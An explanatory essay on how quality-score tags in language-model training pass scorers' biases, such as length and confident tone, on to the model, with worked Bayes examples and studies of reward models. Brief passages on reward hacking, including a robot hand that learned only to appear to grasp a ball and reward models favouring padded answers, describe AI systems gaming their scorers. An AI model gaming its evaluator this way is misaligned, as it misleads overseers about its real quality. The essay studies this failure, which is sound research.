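# How quality-score tags pass on the biases of whoever assigned the scores

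## Score tags, identity tags and how a model learns from them

A score tag is a number or grade placed next to a training text to show how a scorer rated its quality. The scorer may be a human rater, another AI model, a classifier or an automatic test. After developers train a language model on many tagged texts, a user can include the top score in a request to get the kind of text that earned high scores.

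Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) give a small example in *Reward-Augmented Data Enhances Direct Preference Alignment of LLMs*. A judge model scores two responses to the same prompt, giving the first a 9 out of 10 and the second an 8. In training, the model sees each response with a request for its score. No response in the data scores 10, but after training the model is asked for a 10 anyway, in the hope that it has learned what distinguishes a 9 from an 8 and can go further in the same direction.

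The effect depends on why the judge preferred the first response. If it was correct where the other made a mistake, a request for a 10 should make the model more careful with facts, but if it was just longer, the same request makes the model write longer responses. The worry about score tags is that a user may have no way to ask for accuracy without also asking for length.

### From next-token prediction to tagged text

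A language model assigns probabilities to the next token (a word or a piece of a word) given the tokens before it. The probability of a whole text x is the product of these steps:

p(x) = p(x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁) · p(x₃ | x₁, x₂) · …

The bar means "given". Training adjusts the model's parameters so that the token that actually comes next in real text becomes more probable. The penalty at each step is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave that token. If the text is "The capital of Australia is Canberra", the penalty at "Canberra" is about 0.69 if the model gave it a probability of 0.5, and about 0.11 if the probability was 0.9.

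Over a large corpus, a model's predictions move toward the frequencies in the text. If seven in ten texts continue with "Canberra" and three in ten with "Sydney", the model gets the lowest average penalty by assigning them probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3. The penalty doesn't depend on whether a continuation is true, which is why *Aligning language models with human preferences* (Korbak, 2024) lists falsehoods among the things models learn from internet text.

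Pretraining is the first long round of this training. Fine-tuning continues it on a smaller set of texts chosen for a purpose, such as good answers to questions. Many developers also train a reward model, which learns from human or AI judgments to score how good any response is. A human rater needs minutes to score a long answer, whereas a reward model can score a whole corpus. The best-known use of these scores is reinforcement learning, in which the language model writes responses and an algorithm adjusts its parameters to make high-scoring ones more likely.

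Conditioning uses the same numbers with less machinery. Developers write the number into the training text and go on with next-token prediction. With c for the tag, the model now learns

p(x | c) = p(x₁ | c) · p(x₂ | x₁, c) · p(x₃ | x₁, x₂, c) · …

and whoever uses the model chooses c. Here is one training sentence in three forms:

| Form | What the model trains on |
|---|---|
| Untagged | The capital of Australia is Canberra. |
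| With a score tag | Score: 9. The capital of Australia is Canberra. |
| With an identity tag | Labeler: Anna. The capital of Australia is Canberra. |

A labeler is a person or model that supplies answers or labels for training. An identity tag shows which labeler or source a text came from, without rating its quality. Changing the tag on a sentence leaves the sentence and the arithmetic of training the same, but it changes which other texts the sentence is grouped with. "Score: 9" groups it with everything else the scorer rated 9, whoever wrote it, while "Labeler: Anna" groups it with the rest of Anna's work, good and bad. The test-time tag, which the user sets when using the model, selects the group for the model to imitate.

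### The two-token procedure

Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, used the simplest possible score tag, with two values. They applied it from the start of pretraining to a small model with 124 million parameters, trained on 3.32 billion tokens of text.

First they cut each document into segments, which were sentences for ordinary text and lines for Python code, and had a scorer give every segment a number. They ran three separate tasks with a scorer for each:

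- For offensive language, a classifier of toxic comments estimated the probability that a sentence was toxic. The score was minus that probability.
- For privacy, a detector looked for names, email addresses, phone numbers and the like. The score was minus the number of hits per character.
- For code style, a checker compared each line with PEP8, the style guide for Python. The score was minus the number of violations per character.

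Segments that scored at or above a threshold then got a special token meaning "good", and those below it got one meaning "bad". For privacy and code style the threshold was zero, so a segment passed only if the checker found nothing. For toxicity the threshold was a probability of about 0.00056, strict enough that some harmless sentences may well have been tagged "bad".

They placed the token directly before each segment, except for a random 1 percent of segments that they left untagged. Leaving these untagged slightly improved the model's general ability, probably because it gave the model practice with untagged text. Tagging each segment worked substantially better than tagging whole documents. They then trained the model with ordinary next-token prediction over the whole stream, including the tags.

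To generate text, the researchers prompted the model with the marker for a new document followed by the "good" token. The model had learned to predict the tags along with the text, so it could write a "bad" token partway through and continue with text to match. To prevent this, they set the probability of both tokens to zero during generation for toxicity and privacy. For code, they blocked only "bad", let the model put "good" before new lines, and deleted those tokens afterwards.

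The "good" and "bad" tokens could as well be called "A" and "B", because the model learns what they mean only from the segments that follow them. "Good" means only that a segment passed the task's scorer at the chosen threshold. In the toxicity task, a false sentence in polite language gets the good token, and in the privacy task, a true sentence with somebody's phone number in it gets the bad one. This isn't a fault in the experiment, since none of the three scorers was meant to check facts.

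### Numbers in place of two tokens

Two tokens discard most of the information in a score, because a segment that barely passes gets the same tag as a perfect one. Zhang and colleagues keep the numerical score. They start from direct preference optimisation, a fine-tuning method that takes pairs of responses and makes the preferred one more probable relative to the rejected one. The method uses only the order within each pair. If two responses score 9 and 8, it trains the model away from the 8, even though that response is nearly as good. If three responses score 9, 1 and 0, and the 9 and the 1 are each paired with the 0, the method treats both as preferred responses and has no basis for favouring the 9 over the 1.

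Zhang and colleagues therefore add a goal score g and rank responses by how close they come to it:

R(x, y, g) = −(g − r(x, y))²

Here x is the prompt, y is a response and r(x, y) is the judge's score for it. In the first pair, when g = 9, the first response gets 0 and the second gets −1, so the first wins. When g = 8, the values swap and the second wins. Each old pair thus becomes two new ones. The goal goes into the system prompt, the standing instruction ahead of the user's message, in words such as "generate responses of score g". When the model is used, g is set to 10.

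This fixes the waste, since the model now learns from the response scored 8 as an example of an 8, but it doesn't remove the judge's biases. The only measure of quality in the formula is still r, so if r tends to be higher for long responses, long responses will come closest to g = 10.

### Where the method came from

Keskar, McCann and colleagues (2019) used both kinds of tag in *CTRL*, a model of 1.63 billion parameters trained with a "control code" in front of every stretch of text. Many codes named a source, such as Wikipedia, one of about 45 Reddit forums, or a page's web address. Amazon reviews also carried a rating from 1.0 to 5.0. The model wrote that a hair product was the best thing the reviewer had ever used when given a 5.0, and that a purchase had been "a complete waste of money" when given a 1.0.

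Those ratings record what customers thought of the products, not the quality of the reviews, though they look like score tags. A 5.0 produces praise, but there is no reason to expect the review to be more accurate or better written. *Plug and Play Language Models* (2019), a paper on a rival way of steering text, used CTRL's high and low ratings to produce positive and negative sentiment.

Keskar and colleagues also ran their model backwards to find which source best fits a given sentence. For "Global warming is a lie." the top three were a forum for unpopular opinions, one for conspiracy theories, and the science forum. The science forum is a plausible match because competing claims tend to appear in the same places. They noted that the model learns only which associations go with which source, not whether an association is "right or wrong, true or false", and this caution applies to any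 identity tag.

The other root is reinforcement learning for games and robots, where an agent normally learns to predict rewards and then to choose actions that bring them. Schmidhuber (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning Upside Down*, proposed making the reward an input. The agent looks back over its record, notes how much reward it got between two moments, and trains to repeat the actions it took between them when the command is "get so much reward within so much time". A record of 1,000 steps holds about half a million pairs of moments, and each pair is a training example. In use, the command can be for more reward than the agent has ever got, and Schmidhuber suggests, for example, twice the best total so far. *An Invitation to Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) gives a shorter textbook version, in which a network learns to predict the action from the situation and the reward, and the reward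 is then set to its maximum.

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Decision Transformer*, applied the idea to the type of network behind GPT models. Each step in their sequences records the reward still to come, the situation and the action. In one example, an agent has to find the shortest path through a graph and loses one point for every step until it reaches the goal. They trained the model only on random walks, but when they asked it for the highest possible return, it produced optimal paths. According to *Beyond Autoregressive RTG* (2026), users of such models generally start from a target above the theoretical maximum.

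Korbak and colleagues trace their method to earlier language models with control codes, such as CTRL, and remark that Decision Transformer's approach mirrors it. The parallel is close, but the source of the score is an important difference. In Decision Transformer's graph example, the return is the negative of the number of steps, so a long walk can't be scored as a short one. With text, a scorer assigns the number, and a wrong answer can look right to the scorer.

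### Why developers keep the bad text

A simple alternative to tagging is to delete low-scoring text and train on the rest. Korbak and colleagues object that heavy filtering damages a model's abilities and that good text is already scarce. A rude forum post may still contain grammar, facts and working code. With tags, the model can learn from the post, and the user can still ask only for high-scoring text.

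Some support for this comes from outside language. Chen and colleagues compared Decision Transformer, which trained on all the data, with plain imitation of the best 10, 25, 40 or 100 percent of it. On most of their tasks, Decision Transformer was competitive with the best of these cut-offs. Finding the best cut-off also required testing them all in the environment first.

Tags can also help in training even if nobody uses them in prompts afterwards. In *Beyond URLs*, Fan, Hashemi and colleagues (2025) pretrained models of 1.5 billion parameters on web pages preceded by either the page's address or a quality score. To produce the scores, a Llama model rated 410,000 pages from 0 to 5 for educational value, and a simple regression model learned to reproduce those ratings. The regression model's output became the tag. With the address or a finely graded score, the model needed 60 billion tokens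 to reach the benchmark results that an untagged model reached after 100 billion. Whole-number scores gave no such speed-up. Fan and colleagues left the tag slot empty during testing, so they never requested a top score.

### The thesis and its two forms

From here on, "truth" means the property the score should track, usually whether an answer is correct. "Bias" is a systematic effect on scores from anything else, such as length or a confident tone, and "noise" is random variation that nothing in the text predicts. A tired rater who gives erratic marks adds noise, which blurs the difference between a 5 and a 10 but doesn't push the model in any particular direction. A rater who likes long answers adds bias, which teaches the model to associate high scores with length. A bias is a "quirk" if only one labeler has it and a "shared bias" if they all do.

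The claim that score tags pass on the scorer's biases has a strong form and a weak form, and people easily shift between them. In the strong form, a model trained on score tags learns the scorer's taste instead of the truth. In the weak form, the model learns both, but the user gets a mixture because no available tag value changes one without changing the other.

The strong and weak forms make different predictions. Suppose raters scoring answers to factual questions favor long ones, and a user raises the test-time tag from 5 to 10. Under the strong form, the answers get longer but their accuracy doesn't change. Under the weak form, they get both longer and more accurate, and no score on the scale produces the higher accuracy at the old length. If the answers became more accurate without getting longer, both forms would be wrong, at least for that model.

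The strong form is true only if the scores contain no information about correctness or the model fails to learn what they do contain. A rater who catches only half of all errors still gives correct answers higher marks on average, other things being equal, and next-token training is good at finding averages. Korbak describes fitting models to human preferences as conditioning on evidence about those preferences. A score is evidence about truth in much the same sense, since it is partial and sometimes slanted but rarely worthless. Before any experimental results, the weak form is therefore more likely to be correct. The exception is a subject in which the raters can't tell right answers from wrong ones. There the scores reflect little besides taste, and the strong form could be correct.

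## Why a high score tag asks for what the scorer rewards

The weak form follows from how next-token training works and one rule of probability, but it takes experiments to find out how closely real models fit the derivation.

### The argument step by step

Write x for the prompt, y for a response and s for its score. The argument rests on two premises:

- With enough tagged data, the model learns the frequencies in that data. Given a prompt and a score, it writes each response about as often as the response occurs among those with the same prompt and score. This distribution is p(y | x, s).
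- The scorer judges the prompt and the response and has nothing else to go on. The chance that it gives the score s is p(s | x, y), which describes the scorer's habits. A falsehood lowers the score only to the extent that the scorer reacts to it.

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for turning a conditional probability around, connects the two:

p(y | x, s) = p(y | x) · p(s | x, y) / p(s | x)

Here p(y | x) is how often the response occurs in the data regardless of its score, and p(s | x) is the share of all responses to the prompt that score s. The fraction is the weight the tag gives a response. Suppose 10 percent of all responses to a question score 10, and one particular response would score 10 in 30 percent of cases. Asking for a 10 then makes that response three times as likely as without a tag. The formula has no term for truth, so the tag makes a correct response more likely relative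 to a wrong one only if the scorer gives the correct one 10s more often. The same condition applies to a long response relative to a short one.

*HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) turns this formula into a training method called SteerLM 2.0. The scorer is a reward model that rates a response from 0 to 4 on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. The researchers convert its output into a probability for each possible rating, then multiply by the probability that an ordinary language model gives the response. They call the result the optimal model and describe the process as "reversing the SteerLM reward model using Bayes' rule". "Optimal" means only that the model's responses match the reward model's ratings. If the reward model tends to give a fluent mistake a 4 for correctness, the optimal model writes that mistake more often when the user asks for a 4.

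Ordinary tag training doesn't force responses to match the requested ratings, so the first premise is an idealisation. Wang and colleagues developed the method to fix this, sampling ten responses to each of 20,000 prompts and training the model toward the ones that the formula favours. A model that fits its tags badly may inherit less of the scorer's bias, but it also inherits less of whatever truth the scores contain.

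Research on agents uses the same formula with an action in place of the response and the total reward in place of the score, as in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?* (Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues, 2022). *A Provable Approach for End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) applies it to several rewards at once, each with its own target.

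The argument applies to good scorers as well as bad ones. An automatic test that runs a program and checks the output measures correctness directly, so a high tag from such a test is a request for programs that work, at least on the cases in the test.

### An example with confident and hedged answers

Take 1,000 answers to factual questions. Sixty percent are correct, and half are in a confident tone while the other half hedge. Tone and correctness are independent, so a confident answer is no more likely to be right. The scorer likes correct answers and also likes confidence:

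| Type of answer | Number | Chance of a top score | Number with a top score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, confident | 300 | 0.8 | 240 |
| Correct, hedged | 300 | 0.4 | 120 |
| Wrong, confident | 200 | 0.5 | 100 |
| Wrong, hedged | 200 | 0.1 | 20 |
| All | 1,000 | | 480 |

A model that fits this data will reproduce the last column when asked for a top score. Of the 480 answers in that column, 120 are wrong, so the tag lowers the error rate from 40 percent to 25 percent. It also raises the share of confident answers from 50 percent to 71 percent.

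Asking for a lower score doesn't help. If the other 520 answers carry a "lower" tag, 54 percent of them are wrong and 31 percent sound confident. The high tag gives fairly accurate answers that sound confident, but neither tag gives that accuracy in the more hedged tone of the lower-scored answers, because the score mixes accuracy with the scorer's bias toward confidence.

These numbers support only the weak form of the thesis. The strong form requires a scorer that ignores correctness altogether. For example, it might give a top score to 70 percent of confident answers and 30 percent of hedged ones, whether or not they are right. Asking for a top score would then leave the error rate at 40 percent and raise the share of confident answers to 70 percent.

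Confident answers are also wrong more often than hedged ones among those with a top score, although 40 percent of the original 1,000 answers were wrong in either tone. Of the top-scored answers, 29 percent of the confident ones are wrong (100 of 340), compared with 14 percent of the hedged ones (20 of 140). This is because a wrong answer has a 0.5 chance of a top score if it sounds confident, but only a 0.1 chance if it hedges. The scorer didn't check hedged answers more carefully, since being correct adds 0.3 to the chance of a top score in both tones.

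Statisticians call it a selection effect when two unrelated properties become related among the cases that passed a test depending on both. In the tagged model's output, a confident tone would be a sign of lower accuracy.

The strength of the effect depends on how the scorer combines correctness and confidence. Suppose confidence doubled the chance of a top score, from 0.4 to 0.8 for correct answers and from 0.2 to 0.4 for wrong ones. Then a quarter of the top-scored answers in each tone would be wrong. Confident answers would still rise to 67 percent of the top-scored answers, so the bias toward confidence would remain even without the selection effect.

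### Errors the scorer cannot see

So far the scorer has treated all errors alike, but real scorers catch some and miss others, such as an invented reference that looks genuine. Ignoring tone, suppose that 200 of the 400 wrong answers contain a visible error and the other 200 a hidden one. The scorer gives a top score to 60 percent of the correct answers and to 60 percent of the answers with a hidden error, because it can't tell the two apart. It gives a top score to only 20 percent of the answers with a visible error.

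That makes 360 correct answers, 120 answers with hidden errors and 40 with visible ones. The overall error rate falls from 40 to 31 percent, but the share of all answers with hidden errors rises from 20 to 23 percent. Hidden errors go from half of all errors to three quarters.

There is also a limit to how accurate a high score tag can make the answers. Correct answers and hidden errors have the same chance of every score, so there are three correct answers for every hidden error under every tag. Even if the scorer never gave a top score to a visible error, a quarter of the top-scored answers would still be wrong. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the example of a robot hand that trained on human feedback and learned only to appear to grasp a ball.

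A scorer with a false belief does more damage than one that can't tell which answers are true. In the earlier example, 70 percent of the texts about Australia name Canberra as the capital and 30 percent name Sydney. If most raters believe it is Sydney, they might give a top score to 70 percent of the texts that name Sydney and 30 percent of those that name Canberra. A model that fits this data would then name each city half the time when asked for a top score. Its error rate would be 50 percent, compared with 30 percent if the user left out the tag.

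### When quality hardly varies

Most scores fall on a scale. Let S be the score, T the truth of the answer, B a biasing feature such as length and N the noise:

S = T + 0.5 · B + N

The scorer puts half as much weight on a unit of length as on a unit of truth. Suppose T, B and N are independent and normally distributed with mean 0, the variance of B is 1 and the variance of N is 0.25. Then the expected truth and bias at a given score s are:

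E[T | S = s] = s · Var(T) / Var(S)

E[B | S = s] = s · 0.5 · Var(B) / Var(S)

where Var(S) = Var(T) + 0.25 · Var(B) + Var(N). A user asks for a score of 3. What the user gets depends on how much the answers in the training data differ in truth:

| | Truth varies a lot: Var(T) = 1 | Truth varies little: Var(T) = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| Var(S) | 1.5 | 0.75 |
| Expected truth at S = 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Expected bias at S = 3 | 1 | 2 |
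| Expected noise at S = 3 | 0.5 | 1 |

Both columns have the same scorer and the same requested score, but the request yields twice as much actual quality as bias in one column and the reverse in the other. If the answers are about equally good, quality can't explain why one of them scored so high, and length is a more likely reason.

A score of 3 is also much rarer in the more uniform data (about 1 answer in 3,800, compared with 1 in 140), but that doesn't explain why bias outweighs truth there. A score of about 2.1 in the uniform data is as rare as a 3 in the less uniform data, and its expected bias (1.4) is still twice its expected truth (0.7).

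Developers often make their data more uniform by deleting bad text or taking all the responses from one strong model, and then tag what is left. Each step may be sensible alone, but together they can produce tags that mostly separate long good answers from short good answers. A tag is most likely to reflect whether an answer is correct when the data still contain many answers that the scorer can recognise as wrong.

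Wang and colleagues' ratings fit this pattern. They compared their dataset with an earlier one in which weaker models had written the responses. Almost every response in the new data was coherent, so coherence varied less, and its correlation with helpfulness fell from 0.63 to 0.50. Correctness varied more, and its correlation with helpfulness rose from 0.85 to 0.94. Complexity and verbosity varied less and became weaker predictors of helpfulness. They also used more raters per response and stricter checks the second time, so the change in spread may not fully explain the changes in correlation.

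The straight-line relation between score and true value depends on the distributions being normal. *When is Goodhart catastrophic?*, an essay on optimising for flawed measurements, describes the same case, in which the true value keeps rising with the score but falls short of it. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) worked out what happens with other distributions. They treated the score as the true value plus an independent error, which can include both bias and noise, and examined the expected true value when the score exceeds a threshold t.

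If true values have no upper limit and very large errors are rare enough, the expected true value grows without limit as t rises. But the errors may have a heavy tail, meaning that enormous errors are rare but not extremely rare. If true values have a much lighter tail, the expected true value then drops back to the plain average as t rises, because nearly all the highest scores come from enormous errors. This is a second way the strong form can arise. It could happen, for example, if a reward model had a bug that gave a huge score to some repeated phrase.

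Tags on a fixed scale offer some protection, because a scale that ends at 10 rules out enormous errors, and Kwa and colleagues note that a bounded reward prevents the problem. They also examined the scores of two open reward models, which seemed roughly normal in two of three tests and were ambiguous in the third. The weakest part of the theory is the assumption that error and true value are independent, which they concede is probably false in practice. Without that assumption, according to *When is Goodhart catastrophic?*, selecting for a high score can give worse results than choosing at random, even if the scorer is unbiased.

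### Noise weakens a tag, and bias steers it

A model can reproduce a rater's bias toward long answers by writing longer ones, but it has no way to reproduce noise such as the rater's good mood. In the example where truth varies a lot, luck contributes an average of 0.5 points to answers that scored 3. When a user asks for a 3, the model writes answers whose truth and bias add up to only 2.5 on average, so fresh ratings of them would average 2.5.

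More noise in the scores lowers both the expected truth and the expected bias. If the noise variance rises from 0.25 to 1, a request for a 3 yields an expected truth of 1.33 and an expected bias of 0.67. The ratio is still two to one, so the tag has a weaker effect in the same direction. If developers instead average four raters who share the taste for length but make independent random errors, the noise variance falls to about 0.06. The expected truth at a score of 3 then rises from 2 to 2.29, and the expected bias rises from 1 to 1.14. Less noisy scores therefore make the model better at whatever the raters agree on, including a shared bias.

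*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) shows that purely random errors in judgment can do little harm. In its model, annotators compare pairs of responses and sometimes pick the worse one at random, most often when the two are close in quality. A simple procedure scores each response by the share of comparisons it wins and picks the highest. As the number of comparisons grows, the quality of the chosen response approaches that of the best one.

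The gain from M comparisons grows only with the square root of log M, so going from 1,000 comparisons to 1 million raises it by about 41 percent. Noisy labels change the constants in this law but not its form, provided the annotators' mistakes are random. If they all favored long responses, more comparisons would only make it more certain that long responses win.

Noise can still do harm, because some kinds of text get more erratic scores than others. Brandfonbrener and colleagues give a simple case with two actions. One always earns 0.99, and the other is a gamble that earns 1 in 1% of cases and nothing otherwise. The only records with a return of 1 come from the gamble, so an agent asked for a return of 1 always gambles and averages 0.01. The equivalent in writing would be a risky joke that a few raters score 10 and most score 2, next to a solid answer that everybody scores 9. A model asked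 for a 10 produces the joke. The raters' moods are unpredictable, but the model can learn that jokes divide them.

In *You Can't Count on Luck*, Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022) study the same problem in a gambling game. The training data contain three actions in equal numbers. One of them always pays 1. Another often pays 1 but otherwise loses so much that it averages −2.5. A model trained on unlimited data and asked for a reward of 1 picks this gamble a third of the time and averages −0.17.

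"You Can't Count on Luck" also proves, more generally, that an agent imitating records with a requested outcome can reliably achieve that outcome only if knowing it reveals nothing about how the chance events turned out. A reward that depends on luck doesn't meet this condition. The paper's method therefore sorts the records into groups that carry no information about luck and tags each record with its group's average reward. In the gambling game, this raised the average result from about 0 to the maximum of 1.

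For text, the closest equivalent is to tag each response with its average score from many ratings. This keeps a response that got one 10 by luck from being tagged like one that deserved it, but averaging doesn't remove a preference for length that all the raters share.

### Reinforcement learning and filtering have the same problem

If tags pass on the scorer's bias, a developer might hope to avoid it by using the scores in another way. The usual alternative is reinforcement learning with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. The measure of distance is the KL divergence, which is zero when two models assign the same probabilities and grows as they differ. With π₀ for the original model, π for the new one, r for the reward and β for the strength of the penalty, the algorithm tries to maximise:

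J(π) = average reward under π − β · KL(π, π₀)

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, show that the best possible π has a simple form:

π*(y) = π₀(y) · exp(r(y) / β) / Z

Z is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives a short version of the proof. Solving the formula for r and substituting the result into J gives J = β · log Z − β · KL(π, π*). The first term doesn't depend on π, and the second is largest, at zero, when π equals π*.

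Tagging and reinforcement learning both multiply the original probability of a response by a factor that depends on the scorer. The factor is p(s | x, y) for tags and exp(r/β) for reinforcement learning. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) describes the reward as the log likelihood in a Bayesian update. If a developer set r/β equal to the logarithm of p(s | x, y), the two methods would have the same target model. A scorer that favours long answers makes long answers more likely under both methods.

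A score tag can't raise the chance of a response as much as reinforcement learning can, at least for scores that are common in the data. Because a probability can't exceed 1, a tag can multiply the chance of a response by at most 1 / p(s | x). This limit is about 2.1 in the example with 480 top-scored answers out of 1,000, and 100 for a score that one response in a hundred earns. Reinforcement learning has no such limit. If a confident tone adds 0.7 to the reward, it doubles the weight of an answer when β is 1 and multiplies it by about 1,100 when β is 0.1.

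Changing the model only slightly also limits the benefit. In Aouad and colleagues' model, where quality is normally distributed, a method that shifts the language model by a KL divergence of K can raise average quality by at most √(2K) standard deviations. A tag that one response in a hundred earns shifts the language model by at most log 100, or about 4.6, so it can raise average quality by at most about 3 standard deviations. If the scorer rewards length or tone, some of this shift goes toward them, which leaves less for accuracy.

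The penalty in reinforcement learning doesn't correct for a bad scorer either. *Conditioning Predictive Models* reports a finding that an explicit penalty gets more measured reward for the same distance from the original model, but no more true reward. Treating the reward as evidence in a Bayesian update doesn't remove its bias. In the 2022 paper, Korbak and colleagues warn that bias can enter a reward model through the choice of annotators and the guidelines they follow.

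Filtering is even more similar to tagging, with a factor of 1 for the responses that pass and 0 for the rest. A model trained without tags on only the 480 top-scored answers would be wrong 25 percent of the time and confident 71 percent of the time, exactly as with a top tag. Similarly, for agents, Brandfonbrener and colleagues give nearly the same guarantees for filtering as for conditioning on a high return. The main difference is that filtering has less data to learn from.

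In the pretraining experiments with "good" and "bad" tokens, Korbak and colleagues also tried filtering and weighting each segment's training by exp(R/β), where R is the segment's score. All three methods used the same scorers. The choice of method affects how much the model learns from bad text and how strongly the scores influence training. To change what the scores reward, a developer has to change the scorer or correct its output, for instance by adjusting scores for length.

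### Does the model already know what a 10 is?

One objection to this argument is that language models have already been trained on many ratings out of 10 before fine-tuning. When Zhang and colleagues put "generate responses of score 10" into the system prompt, the model may therefore connect the phrase with excellence in general, and not just with the preferences of the judge that scored the fine-tuning data.

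The objection has some force when there is little tagged data. The first premise assumes enough data for the model to learn what each tag goes with, and until then the tag's older meaning also matters. Suppose the older meaning of "score 9" has the influence of 1,000 examples. It contributes less than 2 percent if the tagged data contain 60,000 responses with a 9, but outweighs them if there are only 200. If the data contain no 10s, what the model does with a 10 depends on the older meaning of "score 10" and on what the model can infer from the 8s and 9s.

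It's less clear that the older meaning, from pretraining, is closer to the truth. Internet ratings also come from scorers with their own tastes. CTRL, which was trained on Amazon reviews with star ratings, produced an enthusiastic review when asked for a 5.0. A pretrained model may likewise have learned to associate "10 out of 10" with enthusiasm or polish. The older meaning could still help against a bias peculiar to one judge, because it averages over very many raters. It would help much less against a bias that most people share, such as a liking for confident answers.

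Experimenters could settle the matter by training two copies of a model on the same responses and scores, one with the normal scale and one with a reversed scale in which 1 is best. If the copy with the normal scale gave more accurate answers at the same length, the numbers' older meaning would be helping it. If the two copies behaved alike, the tags would have only the meaning that the scorer gave them. The objection doesn't apply to the "good" and "bad" tokens in the pretraining experiments, because they had no earlier meaning for the model.

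### Requests above any score in the data

Another objection concerns requests for a score that no response in the data received. In Zhang and colleagues' example, the request is for a 10, but the two responses scored 9 and 8. Then p(s | x) is zero for s = 10, and Bayes' rule would require dividing by zero, so the argument so far doesn't apply. The model will still write something, and what it writes depends on how it extends the pattern from lower scores.

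If examples scored 9 are both more accurate and longer than those scored 8, the data don't show which of the two trends to continue.

Length may even influence high scores more than accuracy does, because accuracy has a maximum. Suppose a judge gives 8 points for a fully correct answer and 1 more for every 300 words. An answer that scores 9 is either correct and 300 words long, or longer with some errors. A fully correct answer can only go from 9 to 10 by adding another 300 words. The higher the requested score, the more of the increase has to come from length, which can still grow.

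*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* describes this kind of failure for reward models. If longer answers are better throughout the training data, the reward model can learn that longer is always better, even though the benefit stops at some length beyond any in the data. The paper also reports that very long answers where a short one would do were a real problem in other experiments with models optimised this way.

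A reviewer of *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* makes a similar point with smiles. A smile is usually a sign of a happy person, but it would mean nothing in a world with more lifelike dummies than people. A measure that tracks the truth well in familiar conditions can stop doing so elsewhere, and asking for a score that nobody has ever earned means relying on the measure outside those conditions.

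The theory of return-conditioned learning, the method behind Decision Transformer, shows how much depends on the data. Brandfonbrener and colleagues ask how far an agent can fall short of the return it was asked for. Their guarantee has three conditions. The requested return must occur in the data with a probability of at least α. The environment must depart from its usual behaviour with a probability of at most ε at each step. And the agent must lower its target as it collects rewards, so that the target always equals what is still missing. With unlimited data and H steps, the shortfall is then at most:

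ε · (1/α + 2) · H²

For a written response with a single score between 0 and 1, H is 1, and ε is the chance that the scorer departs from its usual score for that response. Suppose ε is 1 percent. If one response in ten earns the requested score (α = 0.1), the shortfall is at most 0.12. If one in a hundred does, the bound is 1.02, which guarantees nothing on a scale from 0 to 1. If the score never occurs, α is zero and there is no bound. Limited data adds another term to the bound, which also grows as α shrinks. Even under ideal conditions, the guarantee covers the score, not the truth, so an agent could meet it perfectly with long, confident answers if the scorer rewards them.

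Brandfonbrener and colleagues tested return-conditioned models on a task in which a point moves around a plane, earning a reward inside a central goal region and receiving a penalty in the ring around it. The training data were random walks that drifted toward one corner, and hardly any ended with a positive total. The models never learned to get a positive return. Decision Transformer did find optimal paths after training only on random walks, so success is possible but not guaranteed. Brandfonbrener and colleagues conclude that the best records in the training data fundamentally limit the method, because it learns from whole records and can't, in general, join the good start of one to the good ending of another.

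Zhang and colleagues prove a more optimistic theorem, in which their method's shortfall from the best possible model shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, where N is the number of preference pairs. However, their bound also depends on how well the data cover the best model's responses, and it measures success by closeness to the goal score. It therefore gives little reason to expect good results far beyond the data, and no reason to expect that a higher score there means a more truthful response.

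Users are safer requesting the highest score that is still common in the data. A footnote in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* suggests a direct test for researchers, which is to request each score in turn and measure the true quality of what the model writes. It would make sense to record length and tone as well. If accuracy levels off at a request for 8 while the answers keep getting longer up to 10, requesting a 9 or 10 only adds length.

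## What raters, reward models and quality classifiers reward besides truth

The worked examples used scorers with made-up preferences. To find out what real scorers reward, researchers change one feature of a text, such as its length, and try to keep its correctness the same. If the score changes, that feature affects the score independently of correctness.

### Length

Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five reward models on school maths problems. Four were recent and scored close to the best on public rankings. The fifth, from 2023, uses an older type of language model called DeBERTa. For each problem, a Llama model supplied a correct solution (171 words on average) and a wrong one (184 words), then padded the correct one to an average of 477 words. A reward model that responds only to correctness should prefer the correct solution equally often at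 either length.

| Reward model | Preferred the correct solution at normal length | Preferred the correct solution when padded |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (2023) | 49.5% | 83.7% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% |

The DeBERTa model does no better than chance when the two solutions are about equally long, so its success with the padded solutions must come from their length. Score tags from this model would fit the strong form of the thesis on these problems, because its scores contain almost no information about correctness.

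The four newer models have the opposite bias. Their developers trained them on data curated to remove the preference for long answers, and they score a wrong solution above a padded correct one in 29 to 44 percent of cases. Prompting with a high tag from one of these models would therefore favor short solutions. The padded solutions might deserve somewhat lower scores if the padding introduced small errors, but a wordy correct solution is still better than a wrong one.

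A model that penalises padding in maths can still give longer answers higher scores elsewhere. On RewardBench2, a benchmark with many kinds of prompts, Skywork-Llama-8B's scores have a correlation of 0.27 with answer length, compared with 0.61 for the DeBERTa model. These figures pool all the prompts and don't hold quality fixed, so part of the correlation may come from longer answers being better. When Fein and colleagues compared 64 answers to the same prompt, the correlation was much weaker, with an average absolute value of 0.10 across the five models.

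Human raters also differ in how much they reward length. For *HelpSteer*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2023) had about 200 people rate responses for helpfulness, verbosity and other qualities. Each response had one rater, who scored it without comparing it to others. The correlation between verbosity and helpfulness was 0.26. For the later HelpSteer2 dataset, Wang and colleagues used about 1,000 raters, with at least three for each response, and each rater scored two responses to the same prompt in turn. They also clarified the guidelines, dropped raters who often disagreed with the others, and discarded about half of all the ratings. The correlation in this dataset was only 0.06.

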